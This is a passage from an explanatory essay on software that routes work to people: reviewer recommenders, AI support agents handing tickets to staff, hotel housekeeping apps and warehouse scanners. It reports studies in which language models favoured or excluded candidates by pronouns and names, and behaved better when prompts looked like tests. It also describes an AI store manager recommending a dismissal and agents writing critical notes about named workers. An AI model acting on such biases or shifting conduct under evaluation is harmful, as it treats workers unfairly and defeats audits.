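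The researchers found little or no loss of quality. The chance that the first assigned reviewer approved a typical small change went from 85.1 to 84.8 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. This suggests that people the old recommender had passed over could do the work when they got it, as Ben might. But approval is a weak measure of quality, because a careless reviewer can approve a bad change. Large-scale changes also tend to carry less risk than others.

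Engineers do not clearly benefit from doing more reviews. When Murphy-Hill and colleagues asked 178 Google engineers to sort 75 tasks, code review was the task they most often described as time-consuming and having little effect on performance ratings. But reviewers also learn about code they did not write and can show colleagues what they know. A recommender that suggests an engineer for fewer reviews may therefore give her more time for her own work but make her less visible.

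Attempts to balance the workload directly have had less clear results. In a randomised test with 28,000 code authors, Meta tried a recommender that factored in workload, and the results were mixed. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also describe a tool at Ericsson that took into account how many reviews each engineer had completed in the past 30 days. Engineers there were evenly split on whether it had spread the work successfully.

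At Google, reviews were more evenly distributed when a tool assigned them than when authors chose the reviewers. Murphy-Hill and colleagues recommend wider use of tools that assign reviews in turn, but warn that these cannot remove inequalities in who has the credentials to review. *Building Bridges, Not Walls*, a conference paper on open-source projects, instead proposes that several language-model agents recommend reviewers together, taking fairness into account. It argues that existing methods often amplify gender and racial disparities because they ignore the biases in old review records.

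### Whether matching alone is evaluation

A company could object that an estimate used only for matching is not an evaluation. A dispatcher who gives Ana a billing ticket because she is good at billing is not appraising her coworker Ben. The estimate concerns one ticket, the software may delete the estimate a moment later, and no manager needs to see it. Ben may also have the highest estimate for another kind of ticket.

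This is a good objection to the claim that such a router disciplines workers. Nothing in *r*(*x*) lowers Ben's pay or threatens his job, and a company can keep the estimates out of appraisals. The objection is much less convincing against the claim that the router ranks workers, because it finds the highest *p*ⱼ by comparing them. The comparison also shapes Ben's work even if no manager hears of it. If senior agents need experience with billing, it may also affect his chances of promotion, whether or not EU law would treat the estimate as profiling.

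The objection is stronger for a router that only imitates past assignments, because it predicts what a dispatcher would do, not how well Ben would work. But if the dispatcher avoided assigning tickets to Ben because of a low opinion of him, the router will continue that pattern even if no one still holds that opinion.

A company can also give a matching score a new purpose without building a new model. Garberson, Mockus and colleagues describe an experiment at Meta with more than 15,000 code changes. To get more qualified engineers to review the risky ones, they used the company's existing reviewer recommender to suggest an additional person. Software for finding a suitable reviewer therefore also helped decide who was qualified for riskier work. This was still task assignment, and it is not evidence that Meta used the scores in appraisals.

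Ben also has less chance to object than the operators at Allied did. He can ask his supervisor for billing tickets, but the supervisor may not know that the router is still using an old record of 30 out of 50. Unless someone shows Ben that record, he cannot point out that 40 of the tickets were hard.

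## AI agents that hand work to people

An AI agent could learn about Ben's record without training on old tickets, by reading what other people had written about him. Many companies now let such agents answer customers directly. The agent is a language model that can search company systems and take actions, such as issuing a refund, and it passes a case to an employee when it cannot finish it. Carter (2026), in *Shared Queues Are Exposing Weaknesses in Human and AI Workforce Management*, writes that these handovers tend to happen when the agent's confidence falls below a set threshold, when a company policy stops it, or when it has misunderstood what the customer wants.

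Suppose a customer writes that a shop charged her twice for a $400 order. The agent finds both payments, but it may refund only up to $100 by itself, so it has to choose a colleague to hand the case to. Its instructions say "route by content". The ticket-sorting program in Anthropic's guide received only the ticket's text, so it could hardly route by anything else. But an agent chooses what to look up during the task, and most places it could look for a suitable colleague also contain facts about people.

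### Where facts about workers get in

| Source | What the agent needs from it | What else it may find |
|---|---|---|
| Staff directory | Who works on billing | Pronouns, office, start date |
| Calendar | Who is free | Medical appointments, part-time hours |
| Ticket history | How colleagues solved similar problems | Who solved them and how quickly |
| Stored memory | Notes from earlier cases | Remarks about how a colleague responded |
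| Message thread | What the customer has already tried | Praise or complaints about named employees |
| Manager's instructions | The office's routing rules | Opinions about particular people |

The company decides which of these an agent has permission to open, so the same product may read a great deal about workers in one office and nothing in another.

The ticket history is the hardest to do without. An agent has good reason to open old tickets to see how the office handled earlier double charges, but each solution is recorded with a name and a time. The instruction "route by content" does not clearly rule out using those details.

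A manager can give the agent a more direct instruction, such as "nothing urgent to Ben this month". The agent is then applying the manager's evaluation of Ben, and it may keep doing so after the month ends if nobody deletes the instruction.

Even an agent that reads only the ticket can encounter a judgment of a worker, because the ticket includes the message thread. The customer might have written "please, not Ben again", which is both part of the task's content and an evaluation of Ben. The argument for separation treats the task's properties *t* and the worker's traits *w* as separate, but this sentence belongs to both.

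For a fixed rule, the assignment is *a* = *f*(*t*), and someone can list everything in *t*. For an agent, it is closer to *a* = *f*(*t*, *c*), where *c* is whatever else the agent has read by the time it chooses. Because *c* may differ from one ticket to the next, nobody can fully list it in advance unless the company restricts what the agent can open.

### What the agent writes about people

Suppose the agent gives the double charge to Ana and adds a reason to the ticket: "Assigned to Ana because Ben has not answered two earlier urgent tickets." Anyone who searches the system for Ben's name will find this criticism of him in a ticket about a customer's $400. Because the ticket was not assigned to him, Ben may never see the comment or get to explain that he was waiting for the bank both times.

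A fixed rule would have recorded much less, perhaps "billing, 09:14, Ana". A manager could still work out that Ben answers slowly, but only by comparing many such entries. The agent's sentence already contains that comparison and leaves out the circumstances.

Handover summaries, reminders and notes on delay can have the same effect. "Second reminder to Ben, no reply since 10:00" is useful to whoever is helping the customer that day, but twenty such notes collected over a year look like a disciplinary file. If the agent searches old tickets before assigning the next one, it will also find its own notes and may use them as evidence. Ben then gets fewer urgent tickets and fewer chances to answer one quickly. Something similar happened to him under the trained router, but here a person who finds the note can read and correct it.

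The handover can also distort the timing. If the agent works on the double charge for 50 minutes before giving up, and Ana then solves it in 20, the ticket has been open for 70 minutes. Ana misses a one-hour target, although she received the ticket only ten minutes before the deadline. Carter recommends measuring the quality of the handover, including whether the employee got the information she needed. That would at least put some of the responsibility on the agent.

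### Slow replies and full screens

Even when a note about a slow reply is accurate, a manager may learn more from it about the workload than about the worker. Chen, Yang and Fu (2026), in *When Human Multitasking Meets Agentic AI*, studied this using chat transcripts and operating records from May to July 2024 at a leading Chinese smart-home company where employees and AI serve customers together.

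Fast employees often get more chats, as Kayla did in Microsoft's example, so comparing busy employees with less busy ones would have been misleading. Chen and colleagues instead used short-term changes in how many chats an employee's colleagues completed. When her colleagues finish fewer, more new customers presumably go to her, for reasons unrelated to her ability.

Each additional unit of multitasking, presumably one more simultaneous chat, slowed responses by 1.706 seconds and lowered a measure of customers' mood by about 1.14 percent. This was partly because employees with more chats open were worse at dividing the work between themselves and the AI.

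The effect is small for each reply, but if it applies to every reply, three extra chats would add about 100 seconds to a conversation with 20 replies. That could easily reverse the ranking of two employees who work at similar speeds. The data are from 2024, and newer agents may need less supervision from employees or leave them with harder cases.

Handovers can also arrive in bunches. According to Carter, an agent that fails once tends to fail several times in a row, so employees get ten quiet minutes and then many annoyed customers at once. Whoever is on shift at that point will have slower replies on record. If a note on delay included the number of open chats, a manager could see that the employee was handling a sudden rush.

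### Does the agent's choice depend on who the people are?

Names, pronouns and locations may affect an agent's choice of worker if the agent can see them, even when nobody has written anything good or bad about the workers. Researchers have tested this for task allocation, but with software teams and invented colleagues rather than customers' tickets.

*Nigerian Software Engineer or American Data Scientist?* (Nakano and Shimari, 2024) describes an early test in which ChatGPT recruited six-person teams from profiles on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The test used 3,657 profiles from four regions. ChatGPT was more likely to give certain roles to people from certain countries, and changing only a candidate's location could change the outcome.

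In *Once Upon a Team*, Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with three cheap models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek Chat. They formed 100 groups of ten real GitHub profiles, with two people from each of five countries. For each group, the model picked six people and gave each one of 56 software tasks. Each model did this ten times per group, making 3,000 team decisions in total.

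All three models were much less likely to pick people who listed their pronouns as they/them. With six places for ten people, the average chance of selection was 60 percent. For a he/him candidate with that chance, changing the pronouns to they/them would lower it to about 4 percent with GPT-4o-mini and Claude, and to 20 percent with DeepSeek. The difference between he/him and she/her was much smaller. Changing to she/her would lower the chance to 54 percent with GPT-4o-mini, and the difference was not statistically significant with the other two models. Nigerian candidates had better odds than Americans with all three models, although the paper's introduction says that Nigerians were at a disadvantage.

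No single stereotype fits all the task results. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek were less likely to give organisational tasks instead of coding to people using she/her than to people using he/him, which fits a stereotype about who runs projects. But DeepSeek was also less likely to give people using she/her clerical and supportive tasks instead of coding, which contradicts a stereotype about who does office chores.

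This study compared different people rather than changing one detail on the same profile. Parziale and colleagues adjusted for factors such as biography length and the technologies mentioned, but the biographies of people who list they/them may differ in ways the adjustment missed. Asking a model ten times about the same ten people also provides less evidence than asking about ten separate groups. A few estimates are unusable, including an odds ratio above 70,000 for one rare pronoun category. All three models are several generations old.

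*Position* (2026), a paper on how to test generative models for fairness, includes a small test with an actual swap. In May 2026, a Mistral model had to decide which of two people, Philippe and Elena, was the top manager and which was the assistant. The model gave no clear verdict in 41 of 50 runs when it had no other information and its answers had little randomness. When the prompt added a few personal details, such as one person's liking for birdwatching and the other's dislike of travelling, the number of unclear answers fell to 12 or 14.

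The model more often chose the person the details were meant to favour. It chose Elena in 25 runs and Philippe in 13 when the details favoured her, and Philippe in 21 and Elena in 15 when they favoured him. The second difference could easily be due to chance. The larger change was in how often the model chose anyone. An agent that finds two equally suitable colleagues might similarly break the tie with a trivial fact from the directory.

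The model's answers also included explanations. One explanation was that disliking travel suited an assistant, who has less need to travel than a manager. *Position* shows a pair of answers with the same kind of reasoning in which the verdict depended on the names rather than the traits. So the reason an agent writes on Ana's ticket may sound sensible without being why she got the ticket.

### Evidence from hiring tests

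More tests cover hiring than task allocation. The hiring tests are less directly relevant, because an agent that assigns a ticket chooses among people who already have the job.

*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested 400 first names, half male and half female, associated with five racial and ethnic groups. When the models matched candidates to a clear job description, they showed little or no average bias between groups. According to the paper, this does not make them neutral, but it does suggest that precise requirements leave less room for irrelevant details. Parziale and colleagues' prompt told the models to form a team without saying what it was for, which may have made irrelevant details more important.

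Test results can also depend on how the task is set up. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) describes an audit of GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 in which the models favored candidates with female names when choosing from a group, but proposed lower salaries for women when assessing candidates one at a time. A company that tests its agent by having it rate employees separately might therefore miss a bias that appears when the agent picks one from a list. *FairFund-Bench* also cites evidence that models give more desirable answers about gender when a prompt looks like a test, so an audit may find less bias than there is in everyday use.

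Asking a model about women as managers is also not enough to detect bias in how it assigns work. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a study by Bai and colleagues in which GPT-4 rejected statements such as "women are bad at managing people", but still preferred men to lead a management workshop. This test is close to task assignment because leading a workshop is a single task.

### When people know that software is judging them

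Workers may also react to an agent's judgments, and their reactions can change the agent. *The rise of the bot boss* (Hill, 2026) describes a study of ClueBot by Nadine Ostern, Jason Thatcher and three colleagues, published in *MIS Quarterly*. ClueBot is a program that started removing vandalism from Wikipedia in 2010 and caught about 70 percent of it at the time. To see how people responded, the researchers analysed several weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders during the bot's approval process.

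ClueBot's task was to judge edits, not the people who made them, but people still felt judged by it because it could overrule an expert's work. After editors objected, the developers refined its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge it. Its error rate later fell. Thatcher pointed out that editors could not change the bot themselves but could complain to a committee that could.

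Ben would be in a much weaker position. Wikipedia's editors were volunteers who could argue in public without risking their pay and could see which edits the bot had removed. An employee may not know that an agent has written about him, and may not want to argue with his employer over it. The study is good evidence that objections can improve such a system, but only where people can see its judgments and have somebody to complain to.

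Knowing about the judgments can also change how people work. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) reports an online experiment with a real work task. Participants who were told that an AI would evaluate them produced more than those with a human evaluator, but the quality was lower for a given amount of output. They were also more likely to use outside tools, including language models. If support staff reacted the same way to an agent's notes, they might close more tickets and solve fewer problems. However, the participants had been told about the AI evaluator, and an agent that only assigns tickets may not have this effect unless employees suspect that someone uses its notes to judge them.

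### An AI manager with a poor memory

In April 2026 the startup Andon Labs asked an AI agent called Luna to set up Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and run it at a profit. Luna had a budget of $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and it hired the staff. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, Luna lists staff schedules among the daily decisions it mostly makes without human input. Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, and that a café the company runs in Sweden passed a labour inspection.

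In August Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to fire an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a staff handbook that required a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal for further lateness. But according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the handbook disappeared from Luna's memory, and Luna kept forgiving the lateness. People at Andon Labs then told Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was the right fit.

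Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reported that Luna recommended a formal warning and then dismissal. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. A remaining employee confirmed the firing to Pirate Wires, whose reporters visited the shop. Reports differ on whether Luna ran on Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

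Luna's case shows how much an agent's judgment can depend on what happens to be in its notes, although it is not content-based routing, because Luna was openly judging workers. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised an article in The Decoder, Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. If a colleague had been late six times and Luna had recorded all six, the two workers would have looked equally unpunctual in its records.

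The gaps in Luna's memory helped this employee. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said that a human boss would probably have fired them much sooner. Such gaps could hurt another worker, for example if an agent kept a customer's complaint but lost the explanation. It is also unclear how much of the decision was Luna's, because asking whether someone is the right fit suggests an answer. Andon Labs itself called the firing a single event in which the company had to remind Luna to act.

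### Restricting an agent and keeping a log

A company can keep this information from an agent by showing it only a few fields, such as the ticket's text, who is on shift and how many tickets each person has open, with numbers in place of names. It can also let the agent choose only the team and leave the choice of person to a short script like GitLab's, so that the model cannot compare Ana with Ben. This solves much of the problem, but a ticket will sometimes go to someone who has never seen a similar one.

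The company can also keep a far more complete record than a human dispatcher would. An agent's software can save every document the model received and every message it wrote. If the log is complete and the saved inputs include nothing about Ben, the agent did not look him up. That is strong evidence against a suspicion that would be almost impossible to disprove about a human dispatcher. At Allied, nobody could check what the scheduling man had heard about an operator before giving him a stinker.

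The log also lets the company rerun an assignment. Suppose it restores the inputs for the double charge and runs the agent 100 times, and Ana gets the ticket 70 times. It then swaps the names on Ana's and Ben's files and runs the agent 100 more times. If Ana still gets the ticket 70 times, the agent was responding to her name, but if she gets it only 30 times, the agent was responding to something else in the files. The company couldn't test a human dispatcher this way, because the dispatcher would remember the first ticket. Andon Labs did something similar when it replayed the lateness case with other models, and found that the most advanced ones would have reached the same verdict as Luna, while weaker ones would have been more hesitant.

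Replaying a routing decision requires the agent's stored memory as it was at the time and the same version of the model. Swapping employees' names in the replay also tests only whether names affect the decision. *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026) found that removing demographic details from a prompt may not be enough, because writing style often carries information about gender. An agent that reads employees' old replies to find out who understands billing may also be influenced by how they write.

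A log does not prove that the agent's stated reason was the real one, and it contains no record of what a manager later did with a note about Ben. To find out whether Ben's tickets were harder than Ana's, someone would also have to compare their task mix over several months.

An agent's own account of its decisions cannot replace a log. When someone online asked for logs separating human decisions at Andon Market from those of its AI agent, Luna, the agent replied by describing its typical decisions and giving an example from that week. The description may have been accurate, but readers could not check it.

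Complete logs also have a drawback for workers. If the company saves every reminder that the agent sends Ben, it has a detailed record of his conduct, and a German works council would have a say over that kind of record. The company could delete the full logs after a month and have the agent record delays only in fixed fields, such as the time, the number of open tickets and whether the employee was waiting for someone else. For Ben's two unanswered tickets, the last field would have read "waiting for the bank".

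## Room assignment in hotel housekeeping

The software that assigns hotel rooms to housekeepers uses far less information than an AI agent with access to a staff directory. According to Proof News' *More Stress, Fewer Breaks*, HotSOS Housekeeping, an app from the travel technology company Amadeus, ranks rooms by guest check-outs, early check-in requests and VIP status, none of which describes the housekeeper.

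Suppose the guest in room 1208 leaves at nine and a VIP wants that room by noon, while the guest in 1210 is staying another night. A housekeeper assigned both rooms will see 1208 listed first. An equally available colleague given the same rooms would see the same order, so the ranking is content-based.

Hotels want an app to assign rooms because they can't check anyone into a dirty room. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Hotel housekeeping on demand*, a 2018 report on the 23-floor Philadelphia Marriott Downtown, explains that how long a room takes to get ready can determine whether the hotel wins or loses a booking. In a 2021 promotional video, Amadeus said that more than 70 percent of global hotel brands relied on its HotSOS products. That figure covers the whole product family, so it does not show how many hotels use the app to assign rooms.

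### From a clipboard to a ranked list

Before such apps, a housekeeper got a paper list in the morning and cleaned the rooms in whatever order she liked. Much of her planning depended on which rooms were check-outs, where the guest had left for good, and which were stayovers, where the guest was staying another night. Check-outs need fresh linen and a deeper clean. Kat Payne, a housekeeper at the Philadelphia hotel, used to clean the stayovers in the morning so that guests would come back to a tidy room. Other housekeepers alternate between the two kinds to rest their muscles.

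With HotSOS, Payne usually saw only a few rooms at a time and had to follow the app's order. Because of this order, guests who were staying on sometimes waited until late in the day for cleaning, then complained to managers that she had skipped their rooms. "We have to take the heat," she told the Inquirer.

The order in which an app assigns rooms can also add a lot of walking. UNITE HERE, a North American union of hospitality workers, asked more than a hundred housekeepers to write down their daily assignments. Aramayo (2025), in *Written Statement of UNITE HERE*, told a US Senate committee about one who had 11 rooms on two floors. The app's order made her switch floors four times and wings three times. If each of these seven moves took five minutes, she spent 35 minutes, about as long as it takes to clean a room, pushing a cart that weighs several hundred pounds.

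The union presumably picked a striking case, and it gave no average for the hundred housekeepers. UNITE HERE (2023) had already used the example in a statement to the Senate, so the example does not show how the software worked in 2025. But Elsa Roldan, a 64-year-old housekeeper in Las Vegas, told Proof News that she also zigzagged between floors, sometimes for 20 minutes.

### What room attendants said about the app

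The most detailed accounts come from a group of researchers who work with UNITE HERE. In their first study, *Designing for Wellbeing*, Spektor, Fox and colleagues (2023) held online workshops, interviews and design sessions with 75 unionised room attendants, all women, between 2020 and 2022. The researchers call the attendants' app "UpKeep" to keep its vendor anonymous. The union recruited the participants, and most were active in changing their workplaces, so they may have been more critical than the average attendant. They were also unusually good with the app.

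Most of these women could not change the order of their rooms, and every participant in the design sessions wanted to. They also described several ways in which the app added to their work:

- It could send them outside their "station", the block of rooms that an attendant normally cleans. One attendant said she could not tell when an unfamiliar room had last had a deep clean, so she did one every time.
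- Supervisors could add urgent rooms without explaining why. They used to do this by phone or in person, when they could mention a sick colleague or a busload of guests.
- Guests who had declined cleaning still asked for towels, sheets and rubbish collection, and the app did not count this work.

The app also affected relations between colleagues. One attendant hesitated to report a shortage of linen because she knew others would have to "run around like crazy" to fix it. The participants considered adding a button for refusing a room, but decided they could not use it without fear of losing their jobs. Spektor and colleagues add that rooms refused by senior attendants could fall to junior ones.

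### A hotel where attendants choose the order

The same app worked quite differently at the unionised West Coast hotel in the second study. For *Working Together* (2025), Spektor, Fox and colleagues visited the hotel for three days in May 2023 and interviewed 60 people, including 37 room attendants. Each attendant cleaned 14 rooms a day and could mostly choose the order.

UpKeep ranks rooms by priority points, but this hotel gave every room the same number. The union contract also allowed attendants to ignore the suggested order, so an attendant could keep tapping "come back later" until the room she wanted appeared. She still had to clean VIP rooms when the app prompted her to. The 2023 study described free ordering as a feature that most hotels left off, but according to the 2025 study, the app does not directly support it. Either way, an inspector who examined only the software would have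 missed the contract clause that let these attendants choose their own order.

The hotel also let a dispatcher assign new work herself. When the researchers watched Dana (a pseudonym), she was replacing rooms that had do-not-disturb signs with others from a list of 33. She knew all 38 attendants on duty by voice, remembered their seniority and usual sections, and tracked their workloads in her head. Attendants complained that dispatching was slow and that they felt ignored, but the researchers admired how well she balanced the work.

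Dana's routing was less content-based than the app's because it used seniority, which is a fact about the worker. The researchers write that dispatchers also consider attendants' strengths and preferences. Yet UNITE HERE wants more of this attention to the individual worker. Aramayo objects that the software treats all workers the same, whereas an experienced manager would consider their strengths and weaknesses. A dispatcher who knows that an attendant has a bad shoulder can give her fewer check-outs. But this requires judging what the attendant can manage, and an attendant who is underestimated might lose work she wanted. Assigning rooms without considering who will clean them prevents both the accommodation and the misjudgment.

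Attendants at this hotel also used UpKeep to give tasks to housemen, who carry linen and deliver items to rooms. Yuki, an attendant, was annoyed that a houseman had left a microwave on her floor, but she raised it with him in the cafeteria instead of entering a request. Typing the request would have taken time, and the app alerts a supervisor if nobody responds. Spektor and colleagues suggest that entering it might have felt like tattling. A request to move a microwave can thus become a report on a colleague, even though the attendant only wants the microwave moved.

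Limited English made some of these problems worse. One attendant could not read English well, so she had memorised that the third box on the screen meant the lamp and the fourth meant the television. If she tapped the wrong box, the wrong person got the job. The researchers interviewed people only in English, so they probably heard less from attendants with limited English.

Christine Riordan, who worked on both studies, and her colleagues also tried to explain why the same kind of software restricts workers more in some tasks than in others. *From Rhythms to Stop, Drop and Roll* (2025), their conference paper on discretion in housekeeping, argues that the effect depends on where the software enters the work process, how uncertain the tasks are, and how often they occur or how much they matter. An attendant chooses her next room about 14 times a day but may report a broken lamp only once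 a week, so by this reasoning, fixing the order of her rooms takes away much more of her discretion than replacing the paper repair form.

### Credits as a measure of difficulty

Many hotels measure a housekeeper's workload in credits, or points assigned to each room. At the West Coast hotel, the union contract set the number of credits. An attendant might have 14 a day, at about one per room. Check-outs, unusually dirty rooms, large suites and travel between floors were supposed to count for more.

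Luz Nuñez, a housekeeper at a resort near Palm Springs, told Proof News that she had to earn 420 credits a day, each worth roughly one minute. Managers could question housekeepers who regularly fell short.

If every room is worth 30 credits, 14 rooms fill this quota in seven hours. But if six of them take 40 minutes each, the day runs an hour over:

(6 × 40) + (8 × 30) = 480 minutes.

The housekeeper earns 420 credits in eight hours, or 52.5 an hour, while a colleague with 14 ordinary rooms earns 60 an hour. If she has to stop after seven hours and has already cleaned the six difficult rooms, she finishes only 12 rooms and earns 360 credits. She then looks slow on record, although she cleaned every room as fast as her colleague would have. A faster worker can even rank below a slower one, as with handle times in call centres.

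Giving harder rooms more credits is a sensible solution. If the hotel knew about the six difficult rooms in advance and gave them 40 credits each, 12 rooms would fill the quota and the day would again take seven hours. Counting credits is much fairer than counting rooms, provided the credits match the work.

Credits also gave attendants a limit they could point to when a supervisor tried to assign them too much work. Kate, an attendant in the 2023 study, used the app to check how many credits she had left. A supervisor who adds a room to a paper list can more easily overlook the extra work.

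### What the credits miss

A hotel knows whether a room is a check-out, but it usually doesn't know what the guests have done to it. "The phone doesn't know how dirty the room is," Nuñez said. Children wet the beds, and guests returning from the nearby Coachella music festival left glitter on the carpets and furniture. A room with too few credits is like a job with a tight rate in the machine shop, except that the room's difficulty can change every day.

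Even rooms of the same type can take very different amounts of time to clean. Jennifer Black, an attendant at the Flamingo in Las Vegas, told Fortune (2023) that she typically had to clean 13 check-outs a day, each of which took between 30 and 45 minutes. At that rate, 13 rooms would take between 6.5 and 9.75 hours. Rooms that nobody had cleaned for several days took longer.

Some of this variation is luck. In a hypothetical hotel where half the rooms take 25 minutes and half take 35, 30 credits per room is right on average. On about one day in five, a housekeeper who gets 14 rooms at random will run at least 20 minutes over. But if she always works on a floor popular with families, where 70 percent of rooms take 35 minutes, this will happen on nearly four days in five.

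A manager who questions only housekeepers who regularly miss their quota will excuse one bad day, but will still single out the housekeeper assigned to the family floor.

Workers can also hide the problem by working through their breaks. Nuñez said she logged the breaks California law requires but kept working, a little more slowly. Her record would then show a full quota and two ten-minute breaks, which makes the quota look easier than it is. Under the old system, a do-not-disturb sign gave her extra time to clean the next room thoroughly, but the app added another room to her list instead.

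At the West Coast hotel, managers and housemen helped attendants with very dirty rooms, but the managers did not change the credits in the app. One said they fixed things later, when doing paperwork. The help probably did more for an attendant than extra credits would have, because it reduced her work immediately. But because the credits were unchanged, the app had no record of how often attendants needed help. The union could have used such a record to argue for lower quotas.

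Better records may also expose workers to more monitoring. Spektor and colleagues found that attendants wanted recognition for uncounted work, but warned that tracking every task and movement could let managers look for idle time. Some of the attendants' suggestions in the design sessions would avoid this problem, such as showing how many days had passed since a room's last cleaning and how far away the room was. A hotel could use these facts about the room to set credits without collecting anything more about the attendant.

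### Do hotels use the records to discipline people?

The evidence is mixed. UpKeep cannot automatically fire or discipline anyone, and Spektor and colleagues had not heard of managers using it to discipline workers. They also consider it less intrusive than the systems in warehouses and ride-hailing, because it collects less data and leaves workers some choice in how to do their tasks.

The records can also protect workers. When a guest at the West Coast hotel reported a missing suitcase, a manager used UpKeep to find out which employee had handled the bags. The employee said he had put everything in the car, and the guest then found the suitcase in the trunk. Without the record, several people might have come under suspicion.

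However, supervisors at the same hotel reprimanded attendants who cleaned several rooms before marking them all as finished. Guests might be waiting for those rooms, but attendants felt that logging each one separately wasted time. Logging rooms in batches also makes the records unreliable. If an attendant cleans three rooms in 90 minutes and enters them all at the end, the app may show 90 minutes for one room and seconds for each of the other two.

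The 2023 study includes a clearer example of unfair blame. Olivia, an attendant at another hotel, said that the front desk sometimes entered a guest's request an hour late. The app then showed that she had already had the request for an hour, and she got in trouble for it. The router used no information about Olivia, but its timer counted the front desk's delay as hers. She did not say how serious the trouble was.

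Some housekeepers objected to the software, but Flores, who worked at a resort near Palm Springs and gave only her last name, found it handy. It gave her a list of rooms and a quick way to reach her supervisor, and she used it to ask for bedsheets. Housekeeping paid better than her previous work harvesting crops for the minimum wage.

Proof News interviewed only three housekeepers about HotSOS, too few to tell whether Flores or Nuñez is more typical. Angwin wrote in *AI Isn’t Just Taking Jobs. It’s Transforming Them* that many workers were afraid to talk, so the reporter had to walk around a resort looking for people who would. Such interviews may miss workers who fear their employer. The West Coast hotel is also limited as evidence, because it welcomed the researchers and had set up its software with unusual care.

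Larger studies are scarce. *Charting the Automation of Hospitality* (Spektor, Fox and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 320 papers and other sources but found limited evidence on how AI and algorithmic management have affected hospitality workers in practice. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Algorithmic Management in Hotel Housekeeping* describes a $75,000 grant for Riordan and her colleagues to conduct interviews and a national survey. Such a survey could show how often hotels fix the order of rooms or question people about their credits, which researchers cannot learn from visiting one hotel.

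### Bargaining over the settings

In 2019, the Culinary Workers Union, UNITE HERE's Las Vegas affiliate, raised its members' concerns about HotSOS with the biggest employers on the Strip. Housekeepers described their experiences to managers at about a dozen meetings. According to the union's secretary-treasurer, Ted Pappageorge, they showed that crisscrossing the hotels made the work less efficient. Amadeus advertised that the app raised productivity by double digits. Each side had an interest in its own claim, and both claims may be true, but of different hotels.

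In late 2022 the union reached agreements with major employers on the Strip. Proof News reports three changes for housekeepers:

- A software feature keeps them mostly near their stations.
- They can clean their assigned rooms in any order. Roldan said she could also clean a vacant room that was not on her list.
- The app's GPS tracking is off.

The hotels kept the software, so the zigzagging must have come from their settings, not from HotSOS itself. The Inquirer had already quoted Amadeus in 2018 as saying that each hotel could adapt the app to its needs. Aramayo also blames managers' "decisions (or indecisions)" about settings. An employer therefore can't defend a bad room order by saying the software requires it, at least if another hotel has changed the same setting.

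The agreements changed how work is assigned more than how it is recorded. The app still measures how long Roldan takes to clean a room and travel to the next. "We don't like to be monitored," she said. She can now avoid pointless trips between floors, so her times should be a better measure of her cleaning, but they still do not show how dirty the rooms were.

Housekeepers who stay near their stations walk less and know their rooms better, but anyone with a difficult station may get difficult rooms every day. In the earlier example, the housekeeper on the family floor would keep missing her quota. The hotel could give that floor more credits, or rotate people between floors and lose some of the benefit of familiarity.

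Unions had bargained over room difficulty before housekeeping apps became common. UNITE HERE Local 40 (2010) announced a contract for 2,000 hotel workers in British Columbia that set a fixed quota of rooms for the first time and included "check-out room drop language". This presumably lowered the quota for housekeepers with many check-outs. Hotels could apply it without software by counting each kind of room.

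The Las Vegas contracts of 2023 went further. Bloomberg Government's *Las Vegas Union Scores AI, Daily Cleaning Wins in Caesars Pact* reported that Caesars would have to give 30 days' notice before changing how it used existing technology. Notice matters here because a manager can change a setting without buying anything, and housekeepers may see only that they are walking more. The tentative agreement with MGM Resorts also reduced room attendants' workloads and expanded the contract language on technology, according to Culinary Union's *Tentative agreement reached between Culinary and Bartenders Union and MGM Resorts International* (2023).

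Both deals required daily room cleaning, which affects the credits even though it isn't a software setting. Sandra, an attendant in the 2023 study, said that she couldn't finish a room in the usual 30 minutes if nobody had cleaned it for four days. If someone cleans the room every day, the check-out takes less time and 30 credits may be about right. Daily cleaning also gives housekeepers more stayovers, which let them rest a little between check-outs.

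Agreements like these depend partly on what happens at work between negotiations. *Building Power From the Bottom‐Up*, a study of hotel housekeeping by Hye Jin Rho, Riordan and three colleagues, describes how union leaders teach each other to use the software, negotiate with managers and adapt collective action to it. Some of the resulting changes become permanent rules. Unions in other cities have started from the Las Vegas wording, and by October 2025 contract language on new technology covered more than two thirds of UNITE HERE's members.

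Most American housekeepers have no such protection, because only about one worker in ten belongs to a union. Michelle Miller, of Harvard Law School's Center for Labor and a Just Economy, called the result a "patchwork of protection". A housekeeper at a non-union hotel can ask her manager to change the order of her rooms, but the manager doesn't have to agree or even tell her that the app has a setting for it.

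## Picking tasks and time records in warehouses

A warehouse scanner can time a worker every few seconds, more often than a hotel app that records when a housekeeper finishes a room. Much warehouse work is picking, or collecting the items customers have ordered. A picker's handheld scanner shows her what to fetch and from which shelf. She scans the item to confirm she has it, and the scanner shows her the next one.

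The software chooses each item based on facts about the stock and the orders. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes how this works at Amazon's American warehouses, where software sends pickers along a path between the shelves. If nobody is picking a path and its orders have to go out, the software gives the path to someone else. Size also matters when items are packed. At Cainiao, the logistics division of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, software prescribes which items go into which box and in what sequence, according to *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*. None of this requires information about a worker's speed or character. If two free pickers swapped places, they would swap items too, so this is content-based routing.

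### Four lines of a scan log

A short, invented extract from a picker's scan log shows how the same data can serve two purposes.

| Time | Employee | Item | Shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | 4127 | Kettle | B07 |
| 10:00:16 | 4127 | Phone case | B09 |
| 10:00:32 | 4127 | Novel | B11 |
| 10:12:32 | 4127 | Lamp | F40 |

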